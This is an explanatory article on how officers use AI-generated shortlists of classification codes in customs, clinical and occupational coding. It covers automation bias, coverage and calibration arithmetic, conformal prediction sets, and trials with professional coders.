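# AI-suggested codes in administrative work: how officers choose from a ranked list, and when the choice is their own

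## How officers assign codes and where the suggestions come in

An official classification is a closed list of categories, each with a code and a definition, that an authority maintains so that different descriptions of the same thing get the same code. The World Customs Organization's Harmonized System classifies traded goods, and more than 200 countries base their customs tariffs on it. The International Classification of Diseases, tenth revision (ICD-10), classifies diagnoses, and the International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO) classifies jobs. Coding means assigning an entry from such a list to a description in ordinary words, such as a line on an invoice, a discharge summary or an answer to a survey question. The officer is whoever makes the final choice of code, and may be a customs inspector, a medical secretary or a statistics clerk.

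The lists are long. The Norwegian ICD-10 has more than 20,000 codes, and the 1988 edition of ISCO has 390 groups at its most detailed level. Most lists are also hierarchical, so each further digit narrows the category. Software can now read the description and suggest a ranked shortlist of codes to the officer.

### What depends on a code

The code assigned to goods at the border determines how much duty is owed. For example, the European Union charges no duty on unroasted coffee beans and 7.5% on roasted ones (Grainger, 2024, *Customs Tariff Classification and the Use of Assistive Technologies*). The same codes are used to apply quotas, sanctions, health inspections and some sales taxes. Mistakes are common. Grainger cites an estimate by Canada's Auditor General that a fifth of the goods entering the country in fiscal year 2015–16 had the wrong code.

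Hospitals in Scandinavia receive part of their money based on the ICD-10 codes they report, and health authorities use those codes to measure the volume and quality of care. Junior doctors usually assign the codes and medical secretaries check them, according to Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia*. They cite a Swedish review that found 22% of main diagnoses in hospital cancer care were wrong, and a Norwegian audit of selected records that found up to 40% were wrong for lung diseases.

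Statistical offices use occupation codes to count the workforce. Epidemiologists use them to estimate workplace exposures with a job-exposure matrix, a table that gives each occupation a likely level of exposure to hazards such as dust and solvents. A wrong code can still lead to the right exposure estimate, because neighbouring jobs often share exposures. *Automatic Occupational Coding through Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Langezaal, van den Broek and colleagues, 2026) tested a system called OPERAG on 36,062 jobs. The system matched the experts' four-digit code in 42.6% of them, yet for the twelve exposures in one matrix it sorted jobs into exposed and unexposed correctly about 90% to 99% of the time. Part of that accuracy comes from jobs with no exposure. Among people whose jobs did expose them to aromatic solvents, the system was correct for 72.7%. In customs, when two neighbouring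 codes carry different duties, choosing the wrong one leads to the wrong charge.

### One description, by hand and with a shortlist

The worked example in *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) is an online seller's listing for a pack of fifty matte hydrogel films for phone screens, made of the plastic TPU.

An officer working by hand starts with an item's material, form and purpose. Plastic suggests Chapter 39 of the tariff, while "for phones" suggests heading 85.17, which includes telephone parts. An alphabetical index or a database of earlier rulings may supply more possibilities. The officer then applies the six General Interpretative Rules. As Grainger explains, the officer always begins with the wording of the headings and the binding notes to each section and chapter. If several headings still fit, the officer chooses the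 one with the most specific description. Three plastics headings could cover the film: 39.19 (self-adhesive plates, sheets and film), 39.20 (other plates, sheets and film) and 39.26 (other articles of plastics). Heading 39.19 is the most specific, and because the film does not come in narrow rolls, its six-digit code is 3919.90. An officer who considers only that the film is plastic and has no obvious heading would choose 3926.90 instead.

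The seller did not write that the film is self-adhesive. Code 3919.90 applies only if it is, so the officer has to know this from experience, look at a sample or ask.

In Zhang and colleagues' system, a language model first turns the description into a list of attributes, adding "self-adhesive" without being told. The software retrieves about forty headings, cuts them to ten based only on their wording, then loads the relevant notes and keeps three. It outputs three codes, each with a confidence score, points for and against, and quoted passages from the tariff. The officer, who starts after this search is finished, can compare the three codes quickly but needs more effort to check whether the attributes the software assumed are true of the goods, or whether the right code is missing from the list.

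### Why a single right code often does not exist

In customs law, every product has exactly one correct code. Grainger states this principle but also points to the many tribunal and court rulings that show how differently people read the same headings. For example, Zhang and colleagues note precedent for classifying a washing machine's control board either as an electrical control panel or as a washing-machine part. Customs at least has binding rulings and courts to settle such disagreements.

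Occupational coding has neither, and its descriptions are often two to four words long. ISCO-88 separates bookkeepers (3433) from accounting and bookkeeping clerks (4121) by skill level, but their listed tasks are very similar, and people rarely mention their skill level when they state their job. The help page for *SOCcer*, the US National Cancer Institute's public tool for coding job descriptions, advises researchers to have two experts code each job and resolve their differences. It adds that even this yields no gold standard, because one description may support several equally plausible codes.

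Inter-coder reliability measures how often two coders give the same code. Researchers often state it as Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ the agreement that chance alone would produce. With hundreds of codes chance agreement is small, so kappa and plain percentage agreement come out close together.

Langezaal and colleagues cite earlier studies in which agreement in manual occupational coding ranged from 42% to 71%. The top of that range may overstate agreement on the complete code, which is what an officer has to enter, because the range may mix it with agreement on the broad group. An earlier paper, *Artificial intelligence exceeds humans in epidemiological job coding* (Langezaal, van den Broek and colleagues, 2023), breaks down the results of one German study, in which two professional institutions and two in-house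 coders coded the jobs of 300 students' parents. Mean kappa was 0.71 for the first digit and 0.51 for the full four digits. In the data behind the OPERAG test, separate coding centres agreed on 51% to 56% of four-digit codes, so around half is a fair working figure.

An evaluation counts a suggestion as right when it matches the reference code, which one or more experts chose beforehand. A competent coder who took the same test, and agreed with the reference code as often as coders agree with each other, would score in the fifties, so OPERAG's 42.6% is not far below a human result. A score of 80% on such data would mostly show that the software had learned the habits of the people who coded the data.

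The title of the 2023 paper has this problem. The paper's system, OPERAS, reached a kappa of 0.57 to 0.78 on the most detailed codes of four classifications, compared with 0.40 to 0.56 for pairs of expert coders. But the researchers trained and tested OPERAS on different parts of the same coded datasets, while the human pairs had worked independently on other data. The result therefore shows that OPERAS can reproduce a coding team's practice, but not that its codes are better.

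Reference codes can also be plainly wrong. Zhang and colleagues reviewed the 226 products, out of 632 in a public benchmark, for which their system's first code differed from the reference code:

| Verdict of the review | Products |
|---|---|
| The tariff rules favour the system's code | 96 |
| The tariff rules favour the reference code | 34 |
| Professionals could reasonably disagree | 83 |
| Faulty description or reference code | 13 |

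One of the 96 is a self-adhesive TPU screen film, whose published reference code is 3926.90. The authors call the audit preliminary, and there are reasons to be careful with it. They reviewed only disagreements, so corrections could raise the system's score but not lower it. A language model also judged each case before the human expert did. The authors report a corrected accuracy of about 85.8%, up from 64.2%, but using their own counts, crediting the 96 and the 13 to the system gives only about 81%.

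### Where the candidates come from

A trained classifier learns from descriptions that people have already coded. Langezaal and colleagues built OPERAS by converting each job description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings have similar numbers. They then fitted a large set of decision trees that together estimate a probability for every code, and OPERAS suggests the most probable ones. SOCcer combines several classifiers, and its score estimates how likely an expert would be to pick the code, which is different from how likely the code is to be correct. Classifiers do poorly on codes that are rare in their training data and can't suggest codes that never occur there.

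Text similarity search needs no past decisions. It compares the description with the official wording, or with an index of examples, and ranks codes by how closely they match. A simple version counts the letters that must change to turn one phrase into the other. Wording is a poor guide when categories are nearly the same. *Improving Quality of ICD-10 (International Statistical Classification of Diseases, Tenth Revision) Coding* (Chomutare, Lamproudis and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Other diseases of tongue" (K14.8) and "Disease of tongue, unspecified" (K14.9). The paper's own tool, Easy-ICD, combines five suggestions from a trained language model with two from text matching, and these sometimes overlap.

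In the newest designs, a search step gathers candidates and a general language model then reasons about them. OPERAG retrieves the thirty ISCO entries closest in meaning to the job description. A language model reads them along with rules that imitate an expert's, and keeps the best five. In a further call, the model picks one and writes a short justification. The system runs the selection five times and takes a majority vote. This design needs no coded examples, and it did well on unfamiliar data, while three older tools reached between 17.7% and 26.0% on the same jobs. But it still handled hard distinctions poorly. Of the jobs that the experts had coded as bookkeepers, OPERAG got 2.3% right and sent 55.5% to the clerks' code, even though its instructions included rules for telling such codes apart.

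Systems also differ in how much of the ranking they show officers. *Explainable Product Classification for Customs* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes a model built with the Korea Customs Service that provides a document explaining its suggestions, while other tools show a number.

| System | What it codes | Codes shown | Score or explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOCcer | Occupations | 10 | Score for each code |
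| Easy-ICD | Diagnoses (digestive diseases) | 5 to 7 | Colour-coded explanation, no score mentioned |
| OPERAS | Occupations and industries | 3 | Confidence score for each code |
| Korean customs model | Traded goods, six digits | 3 | Document of reasons |
| US wage-survey autocoder | Occupations | Up to 2 | — |

### Three ways to divide the work

The officer may choose from a list. SOCAssign, the companion program to SOCcer, shows an expert the ten candidates, but the expert can also pick any code from the whole classification or type one in. It accepts up to three codes per job, for descriptions that support more than one.

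The officer may instead confirm a single answer. OPERAG outputs one code with a brief justification, so an officer who doubts the code has to start the search again without a list of alternatives. Langezaal and colleagues warn that plausible reasoning beside a wrong code may lead an expert to accept it. A shortlist becomes more like a single answer if the screen pre-selects the first entry.

Alternatively, the officer sees only the cases in which the software has low confidence. Codes whose probability is above a chosen auto-coding threshold are accepted without review. OPERAS sets this threshold at 95% by default. For French industry codes, 57.4% of the predictions met the threshold and 97.0% of those matched the reference code, so about 17 of every thousand entries would receive a mismatched code that nobody reviews. A lower threshold lets through far more mismatches. NCI recommends expert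 review of six-digit SOCcer codes that score below 0.3, and of jobs whose two best codes score within 0.1 of each other. By NCI's own figures, a code that scores 0.50 is expected to match an expert's code only 51% of the time, but a study that applied only the 0.3 cut-off would accept it without review.

### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias means following a system's output when other available information shows that it is wrong, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, the shortlist for the phone film might put 3926.90 first, and the officer might accept it even though the invoice on the desk describes the film as self-adhesive, which is evidence against that code. Grainger's informants listed "The software told us" among the usual shortcuts in tariff classification.

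Anchoring happens when the first value or option a person sees influences their final judgement. It can happen even when that first option isn't wrong. For example, a survey respondent may say that she "keeps the accounts for a small firm". An officer who sees 4121 at the top of the list may read this as clerical work, while a colleague who sees 3433 first may read it as a bookkeeper's job, and nothing in the file contradicts either of them. The Korean Institute for Basic Science (IBS) project page for the customs model, *Explainable Product Classification Model*, quotes one officer as saying that the tool "gave a rough idea of final decision I had to make". The officer meant this as praise, but a rough idea can also act as an anchor when officers see it before forming their own view of the case.

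Automation bias and anchoring call for different measurements. Researchers can detect automation bias by recording what officers do with suggestions known to be wrong. To detect anchoring, they have to show different officers the same case with the candidates in a different order, because in an ambiguous case the reference code can't show whether the order influenced an officer's choice. Most studies of coders use neither method and instead measure time and agreement with the reference code. In their 2024 protocol for Easy-ICD, Chomutare and colleagues planned to examine how often coders adopt wrong suggestions. In the 2025 report of the trial, the team gives coding times and accuracy and states that it performed no ancillary analyses.

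## What a shortlist can and cannot do: the arithmetic

Coverage is the share of cases in which the right code is among the $k$ codes on the shortlist. Developers can measure it without officers, by running the software on descriptions that already have a reference code. But an office needs to know how accurate its officers' final codes will be, which also depends on what officers do when the right code is on the list and when it is missing.

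### The officer's accuracy with a list

Let $c$ be coverage, $s$ the chance that the officer picks the right code when the list contains it, and $r$ the chance that the officer finds the right code when the list does not contain it. The officer's accuracy is then

$$A = c\,s + (1-c)\,r.$$

Suppose an officer working without software is right in 70% of cases. The software's list includes the right code in 75% of cases ($c = 0.75$), and the officer picks it in 85% of those ($s = 0.85$), which contributes 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375 to accuracy. If the officer still finds the right code in 30% of the remaining cases ($r = 0.30$), overall accuracy $A$ is 0.6375 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.7125, slightly better than working alone. If $r$ is only 0.10, $A$ falls to 0.6625, and the officer would have done better without the list. The list breaks even at $r = 0.25$. Coverage is the same throughout, so on its own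 it is a poor guide to final accuracy.

To see where the harm comes from, split the officer's unaided accuracy in the same way. Write $u_1$ for unaided accuracy on the cases where the list contains the right code and $u_0$ for unaided accuracy on the rest. The list helps when

$$c\,(s-u_1) > (1-c)\,(u_0-r).$$

The left side is the gain from having fewer codes to choose from. The right side is the loss from officers settling for a listed code when they would otherwise have found the right one. If unaided accuracy is 0.70 in both groups, the gain is 0.1125, and the loss is 0.10 when $r = 0.30$ and 0.15 when $r = 0.10$. In practice $u_0$ is probably lower than $u_1$, because a description too vague for the software is often too vague for a person. Both the loss and the gain are then smaller.

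The design of the screen partly determines $r$. *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (Straitouri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposes a system in which the expert has to choose from the list, which sets $r$ to zero. In the example, coverage would then have to exceed 0.70/0.85, or about 0.82, for officers to do better with the list than alone. The paper argues for the restriction because, if experts may go outside the list, good results depend on their knowing when to do so, which the designer can't control. The restriction is reasonable when coverage is very high, but at a coverage of 0.75 it rules out every correct code that officers would have found outside the list by searching the classification themselves.

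Researchers who log each list can estimate $r$ by separately scoring the cases where the list omitted the reference code. They can't tell from a single accuracy figure for the whole trial whether the lists were good or the officers were good at working around bad ones.

### Coverage on test data and in use

In *Multilingual hierarchical classification of job advertisements for job vacancy statistics*, Beręsewicz, Wydmuch and colleagues (2024) trained models to code Polish job advertisements. They refer to coverage as "recall@k". When each case has one right code, coverage at $k = 1$ is ordinary accuracy. A list of $k$ codes has the best overall coverage when it contains the $k$ codes with the highest true probabilities, so better probability estimates also mean better lists.

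Coverage, the share of cases in which the list includes the right code, often rises quickly with the first few codes and then levels off. *Breaking the HISCO Barrier* (Dahl, Johansen and Vedel, 2024) presents OccCANINE, a language model that assigns codes from a historical version of ISCO to job descriptions in old censuses and registers. Its first suggestion is right in around 96% of test cases, and one of its first two is right in more than 98%. Dahl, Johansen and Vedel conclude that many of the model's errors are very plausible alternatives to the right code.

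Including similar codes makes a shortlist more likely to contain the right one, but it also makes the officer's choice harder. An officer who always accepted OccCANINE's first code would be right about 96% of the time, and a second code can add only about two points to that. An officer who replaces slightly more than 2% of the correct first codes loses the whole gain.

Coverage figures also depend heavily on where the test cases come from. OccCANINE's accuracy drops to around 80% on descriptions that never appeared in its training data. On a German denazification survey, which the researchers had kept out of training, it agreed with the existing codes in 63.8% of cases. Faulty reference codes can account for part of such a gap. On British bankruptcy records, agreement rose from 63.8% to 72.0% once the researchers removed entries already labelled "no occupation", because some of them described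 real occupations.

Price statistics provide a more extreme case. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) cites work by Montbroussous and Monziols on a model that was right on 97.4% of pre-labelled test data. On new data from discount shops, the model coded 41.4% of expenditure correctly. The two percentages may not measure the same thing, since a few wrong codes on high-selling products can affect a lot of expenditure, but this is unlikely to explain most of the 56-point gap.

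An office therefore has to measure coverage on its own records. Dahl and colleagues recommend checking at least 100 randomly chosen cases. That is enough to discover that a system has failed on a new source. But if coverage is near 75%, a sample of 100 has a margin of error of about 8.5 points either way, which is too wide to reliably distinguish 75% from the 82% that a forced-choice list would need in the example above.

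### Calibration

Many systems show a probability next to each code. These probabilities are calibrated if about 80% of the codes shown at 80% are right, and likewise at every other level. To check this, an analyst takes cases with reference codes, sorts the suggested codes into bins by stated probability, and compares the average stated probability in each bin with the share of codes that were right. Each bin needs many codes, because even with 200 in the 80% bin, chance alone can move the observed share by about 5.5 points in either direction.

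Langezaal and colleagues checked OPERAS in this way, using bins five points wide. The top bin matters most, because it holds the codes that OPERAS accepts without review by default:

| Classification | Codes with confidence of 95–100% | Share of these that matched the reference code |
|---|---|---|
| French industries (NAF) | 57.4% | 97.0% |
| French occupations (PCS) | 43.1% | 94.5% |
| ISCO-88 | 21.5% | 94.6% |
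| ISCO-68 | 20.7% | 95.4% |

If OPERAS were perfectly calibrated, each figure in the last column would lie between 95% and 100%, and they are all close to that range. But near the top of the scale, a small gap can mean a large relative error in the mismatch rate. If the French occupation codes in this bin had an average stated confidence of 98%, a match rate of 94.5% would mean that 5.5% were mismatches, nearly three times the 2% implied by the stated confidence. The test cases also came from the same datasets as the training cases, so the calibration may not hold for data from a new source.

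A calibrated program can still be uninformative. If 3% of workers are shop assistants, a program that gives the shop assistant's code a probability of 3% for every description is calibrated for that code but useless. A model can also be calibrated on average while overstating its confidence for some codes and understating it for others.

Sometimes the number on the screen isn't a probability at all. The Zimbabwe National Statistics Agency began automating its occupation coding in October 2025 with a tool called SOCCoder (a different program from the American SOCcer). Munongerwa (2025), in *Automating Occupation Coding in Zimbabwe*, shows its output for maize farm workers:

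| Code | Occupation | "Confidence" |
|---|---|---|
| 9211 | Crop farm labourers | 0.85 |
| 6111 | Field crop growers | 0.72 |
| 9212 | Livestock farm labourers | 0.60 |

These values sum to 2.17. Beręsewicz and colleagues note that if a job has exactly one right code at a given level of the classification, the probabilities of all the codes at that level must sum to 1. Any three of them can therefore sum to at most 1. SOCCoder is a text similarity search that gives more weight to distinctive words, so its "confidence" most likely measures how similar the wording is.

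Dividing each value by 2.17 would make them sum to 1 (0.39, 0.33 and 0.28), but they still wouldn't be probabilities. The division would assume that the right code is always among the three, and the new numbers would not be based on how often such codes are right. To find that out, the agency would have to take jobs that people have already coded and count how often a first suggestion with a score near 0.85 was right. The answer could be 95% or 60%. This matters because the workflow that Munongerwa describes adopts high-confidence codes, verifies moderate ones and reviews low ones closely. With a cut-off of 0.70, two different codes for the same maize worker would both count as high-confidence.

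### When to assign a code without review

With a calibrated probability, an office can work out which cases are worth an officer's time. Let $p$ be the probability that the software's first code is right, $L$ the cost of an error, $h$ the cost of one review, and $e$ the share of reviewed cases in which the officer enters a wrong code. Assigning the code automatically has an expected cost of $(1-p)L$. Sending the case to an officer costs $h + eL$. Automatic coding is cheaper when $(1-p)L < h + eL$, which rearranges to

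$$p > 1 - e - \frac{h}{L}.$$

Suppose officers get 15% of cases wrong, a review counts as a loss of 1 unit, and an error counts as a loss of 50. The auto-coding threshold is then 1 − 0.15 − 0.02 = 0.83. At $p = 0.90$, the expected loss is 5 units for automatic coding and 8.5 for review. At $p = 0.75$, the expected loss for automatic coding is 12.5, so the officer should review the case.

As errors become more expensive, $h/L$ shrinks and the threshold approaches $1-e$, the officer's own accuracy. It never goes higher, because however serious an error is, review only reduces errors if the officer is more accurate than the software on that case. OPERAS's default threshold of 95% would follow from this rule if, for example, officers made errors in 3% of cases and a review cost a fiftieth of an error. (The thresholds that agencies actually use come later, with the records from systems in use.)

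A 3% error rate looks optimistic for occupations. In the Polish study, three employment-office experts coded the same advertisements, and pairs of them agreed on 66% to 74% of six-digit codes before discussing their differences. If each expert is right with probability $q$, and two experts never make the same mistake, they agree in about $q^2$ of cases. An average agreement of 70% gives $q \approx 0.83$ and an error rate of about 17%. Shared mistakes would raise agreement without raising accuracy, so the true error rate could be higher. With $e = 0.17$ and the same costs as before, the threshold is 0.81.

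The rule takes $e$ as fixed, but officers reviewing a case usually see the software's suggestion. If they always accept it, their error rate is $1-p$. An office that assumes $e = 0.15$ would then send a case with $p = 0.75$ to review and expect a cost of 8.5 units, but the real cost would be 1 + 0.25 × 50 = 13.5, because the review adds its own cost and removes no errors. To choose a threshold, the office therefore needs to measure the error rate of officers who see suggestions, on cases near the threshold, which tend to be harder than average.

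The rule also fails when some errors cost more than others. Suppose the software's first code has a probability of 0.90, and the other 0.10 belongs to a code that requires an import licence. Missing that code costs 200 units. The officer would almost never miss it, and mostly confuses neighbouring codes with the same duty, which costs 10 units per error. Automatic coding then costs 0.10 × 200 = 20 units on average, and review costs about 1 + 0.15 × 10 = 2.5. If the office used a rule based on an average error cost of 50, it would still accept the code automatically, because 0.90 is above the threshold of 0.83. The office should instead multiply the probability of each alternative code by the cost of missing it, add up the results, and compare the total with the cost of review, including the officer's likely errors.

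Miscalibration has a similar effect. If codes with a stated confidence of 0.90 are right only 75% of the time, accepting one automatically costs an average of 12.5 units instead of the expected 5. Reviewing it would have cost 8.5. Over 10,000 such cases, the office loses 40,000 units compared with review, and since nobody reviews these cases, the ordinary workflow won't reveal the loss.

The average accuracy of the accepted codes can also be misleading. A batch above the threshold may be 97% right because most of its codes have probabilities near 1, while the codes just above the threshold are right far less often. Dahl and colleagues suggest sorting predictions by confidence and checking a small sample around the intended cut-off. As an example of how much work a stricter cut-off can leave, they describe an earlier study of German survey data by Gweon and colleagues, in which coding everything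 automatically gave 65% accuracy and reaching 90% required people to code around 40% of cases by hand.

### Building a prediction set

A fixed list of five codes is too long for an easy case and may be too short for a hard one. A prediction set varies in length so that it contains the right code at a target rate, such as 90%. The usual way to build one is conformal prediction, which requires no assumptions about the model and few about the data, according to the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024).

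The office first sets aside cases that have reference codes and that the software did not see in training. Real calibration sets should have hundreds of cases or more, but 19 are enough to show the steps:

1. For each calibration case, take the probability that the software gave to the right code and subtract it from 1. A case whose right code received 0.95 scores 0.05, and one whose right code received 0.07 scores 0.93. High scores mean that the software did badly.
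2. Sort the 19 scores from lowest to highest.
3. For a target of $1-\alpha = 0.90$ with $m = 19$ cases, compute $(m+1)(1-\alpha) = 18$, rounding up if necessary, and take the 18th score as the cut-off. Suppose it is 0.78.
4. For each new case, list every code whose score is at most 0.78, which means every code with a probability of at least 0.22.

Suppose a new job description receives 0.48 for bookkeeper (3433), 0.39 for accounting clerk (4121) and less than 0.10 for every other code. The officer sees the first two codes. If a clearer description receives 0.91 for one code, the set contains only that code. The set can also be empty, if no code reaches 0.22. An office would probably send such a case to manual coding.

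The method works because of a simple counting argument. If the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The right code makes it into the set when the score is in one of the lowest 18 places, and the chance of that is 18/20, or 90%. More generally, Straitouri and colleagues give the guarantee as

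$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P(\text{right code in set}) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{m+1},$$

where the upper limit assumes that no two scores are tied.

This probability is an average over all the calibration samples the office might have drawn. An unlucky sample can give a cut-off that is too strict. With 19 cases, the true coverage has about a one-in-twelve chance of being below 80%. With 999 cases, the true coverage will usually be within two percentage points of 90%.

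The argument does not depend on the scores being probabilities. The agency could subtract SOCCoder's similarity values from 1 and follow the same steps. A poor model still reaches the target coverage, but with longer sets. The argument does require new cases to resemble the calibration cases. A new questionnaire or a new kind of product breaks that condition, and coverage can then fall as accuracy did on the discount-shop data. The "right code" here means the reference code, so if the experts who coded the calibration cases shared a mistaken habit, the sets will contain their mistakes at the target rate.

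### Common codes can hide rare ones

The guarantee holds on average over cases and not for each code. Bhattacharyya, Ding and Barber (2026), in *Conformal prediction with macro-coverage guarantees*, write overall coverage as a sum over codes $y$ in which each code counts in proportion to how common it is:

$$P(\text{right code in set}) = \sum_{y} p(y)\,P(\text{right code in set} \mid \text{right code is } y).$$

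In a classification of 100 codes, 40 common codes might account for 95% of cases. If the sets contain the right code in 94% of common cases but only 14% of rare ones, overall coverage is 0.95 × 0.94 + 0.05 × 0.14 = 0.90. The office has met its target, but when the right code is one of the 60 rare ones, the officer usually won't see it in the set. For these cases, $c$ in the first formula is 0.14, so the result depends almost entirely on $r$.

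Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, point to a further problem when people's choices become training data for the next version of the model. If the lists omit rare codes, people choose them less often, and the next version has even fewer examples of them.

The obvious remedy is to set a separate cut-off for each code, using only calibration cases with that code. But for 90% coverage this needs at least nine calibration cases per code, and any code with fewer has to go on every list. In the Polish data, almost a third of the 2,911 codes have fewer than ten examples in total, so every list would contain many hundreds of codes.

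Ding and colleagues offer two compromises that keep some guarantee for overall coverage. One divides the probability of each code by how common the code is before applying the cut-off. For example, a code with a probability of 0.50 that accounts for 5% of jobs would score 10, while a code with a probability of 0.04 that accounts for 0.1% of jobs would score 40 and enter the list first. The other sets each code's cut-off between the one shared by all codes and the one calculated for that code alone. It guarantees 80% coverage where the standard method guarantees 90%, although coverage stayed close to the target in their tests on plant and animal photographs.

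Bhattacharyya and colleagues go further and guarantee macro-coverage, the plain average of the coverage rates of all codes. (In the example with 100 codes, macro-coverage is only 46%.) This too requires data, because with a target of 90%, the method has to list every code if those without calibration cases make up more than 10% of the average. The Polish register of vacancies has 822,000 coded advertisements but no examples for about 15% of the codes. An office could give these codes less weight, but then the guarantee would mean little for them, or it could average over broader groups of codes. Averaging over groups seems more useful for tariff or disease codes, where the hierarchy already supplies the groups, but a rare code within a common group could still be missing from most lists.

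### How long the list should be

A longer list raises $c$ but usually lowers $s$, because the officer has more chances to pick a wrong code. The following figures are invented, with $r$ fixed at 0.20:

| Codes shown | $c$ | $s$ | Officer's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

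Lengthening the list from five codes to ten adds the right code in another 6% of cases. Officers choose correctly in 80% of those cases instead of 20%, which raises overall accuracy by 3.6 points. But they also make more wrong choices when the right code was already among the first five, which lowers overall accuracy by 5.1 points.

How quickly $s$ falls depends on which codes the list adds. Straitouri and colleagues estimate $s$ from how often experts confuse one code with another when they work without a list. In their model, the chance of picking the right code from a list is the expert's usual rate of choosing that code, divided by the sum of the usual rates for every code on the list. An officer working alone might code 60% of bookkeepers correctly, code 30% as accounting clerks and spread the other 10% over many codes. If the list has only the bookkeeper's and the clerk's codes, $s$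 is 0.60/0.90, or 0.67. If it has the bookkeeper's code and four codes that the officer would choose 1% of the time each, $s$ is 0.60/0.64, or 0.94, even though the list is longer. Software that makes near misses tends to produce the first kind of list, and narrowing the choice to two codes does not give the officer the missing fact about the job.

In the model, officers who must choose from the list are as accurate as the software when the list has one code, and as accurate as they would be unaided when it has every code. A list of intermediate length can beat both when the software rules out codes that officers tend to confuse. In the simulations by Straitouri and colleagues, the best lists reduced the expert's errors by about 80%. However, the simulated experts chose according to the model's formula, so neither the order of the codes nor any displayed probability could influence them.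 Later experiments with real people test how far the result holds.

Straitouri and colleagues choose the target coverage by trying every possible cut-off and keeping the one that gives the expert the highest estimated accuracy. This is better than choosing 90% because it is a round number. In the table above, accuracy is highest with a list that has 85% coverage. The drawback is that the standard guarantee assumes the office fixed its target before looking at the calibration cases. The best cut-off also depends on which codes the people who supplied the data tend to confuse, so a list tuned to experienced coders may be too long or too short for a new one.

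## Trials with professional coders and customs officers

The most direct evidence on suggested codes comes from trials in which professional coders worked both with and without them. Langezaal, van den Broek and colleagues (2025, *OPERAS decision support system versus manual job coding*) tested OPERAS on French occupation and industry codes. The Easy-ICD trial by Chomutare and colleagues used Swedish discharge summaries from a gastrointestinal department. Two more trials took place in Taiwanese hospitals, a small one in New Taipei (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021, *Automatic ICD-10 Coding and Training System*) and one that followed ten coders for 13 weeks in Kaohsiung (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM for ICD-10-CM coding*).

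| Trial | Coders | Material | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPERAS, France | 5 | 652 job descriptions | Each coder did 326 by hand and the other 326 with the tool |
| Easy-ICD, Norway and Sweden | 15 | 20 discharge summaries | Each coder did 10 by hand and the other 10 with the tool |
| Kaohsiung, Taiwan | 10 | 10,688 discharge summaries | Coders rotated weekly between manual coding and three models |
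| New Taipei, Taiwan | 8 | 60 discharge notes | Each coder did 10 by hand, then 5 others with the tool |

### Coding time

OPERAS shows its three suggestions in a dropdown menu. When the coder hovers over a code, the official index entry appears. The five coders in the trial had between six months and fifteen years of experience, and none had used such a tool before. The researchers drew two sets of job descriptions from CONSTANCES, a large French health cohort, and matched them for difficulty. Two coders started by coding by hand, and three started with OPERAS.

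The median time per description was about 61 seconds by hand and 38 seconds with the tool, a reduction of 37%. All five coders were faster with OPERAS, by 12 to 34 seconds at the median. The mean matters more for planning staff time, because a few slow cases take up a large part of the day. It fell from 83.5 to 62.9 seconds, a reduction of 25%, which saved about 1.9 of 7.6 hours over 326 descriptions.

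The researchers lost 26% of the timing records because screen recordings were missing or damaged, although the full, uncleaned data gave similar results. The manual condition used a spreadsheet, so some of the time saved may come from other parts of the OPERAS screen rather than the suggestions. The coders checked every suggestion, whatever its probability, and none used automatic coding. Langezaal and colleagues expect the time to fall further as coders come to trust the tool, which is plausible, but part of that reduction would come from checking suggestions less.

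Easy-ICD gave a less clear result. Chomutare and colleagues report a median saving of 123 seconds, or 46%, on long notes. They found no significant difference on short notes, where the raw median was longer with the tool (119 seconds) than without it (101.5 seconds). They conclude that such tools are more useful for longer texts.

The trial's design can't establish this, because for each type of note, the people who coded by hand were different from those who used the tool. Nine participants coded the long notes by hand and the short notes with the tool, while the other six did the reverse. The notes were in Swedish, but six of the nine people in the first group were Norwegian, compared with one of the six in the second. On long notes, the trial therefore compared mostly Norwegian coders working by hand with mostly Swedish coders using the tool, and on short notes the groups switched methods.

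A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the tool saves $e$ seconds on any note, and the mostly Norwegian group takes $g$ seconds longer than the other group with either method. The two reported differences then give

$$e + g = 123, \qquad e - g = -11,$$

so $e = 56$ and $g = 67$. A saving of 56 seconds on every note would fit these two differences as well as a large saving on long notes and none on short ones. The tool may well save more time on long notes, since there is more reading to skip, but the trial can't separate that from the difference between the groups.

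The web application assigned participants to the two groups alternately, which is not true randomisation, though participants couldn't see which group came next. Alternating 17 people gives groups of nine and eight, so both participants with unusable data must have come from the second group. With so few people, true randomisation could easily have produced the same imbalance. Assigning Norwegians and Swedes separately would have prevented it.

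The statistical test also treated the notes as independent, although each participant supplied ten in each condition and a slow coder is usually slow on all ten. If the times of one person's notes have a correlation of 0.3, the 150 long notes carry about as much information as 41 independent ones. The 95% confidence interval for the saving, reported as 81 to 164 seconds, would then widen to roughly 40 to 200. It would still exclude zero, but this correction does not address the difference between the groups. In their protocol, Chomutare and colleagues had planned to recruit up to 30 participants and use paired tests, which compare each coder's own results across conditions.

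The Kaohsiung trial was much larger and took place in routine work. Ten certified coding specialists rotated between manual coding and three models: HAN, an older neural network that highlights key terms, and two language models, PubMedGPT-2 and BioMistral. An eleventh coder, who was close to retirement, withdrew because they were unwilling to use the AI interface. Mean coding time was significantly shorter with all three models than by hand. PubMedGPT-2 reduced it most, followed by BioMistral and HAN.

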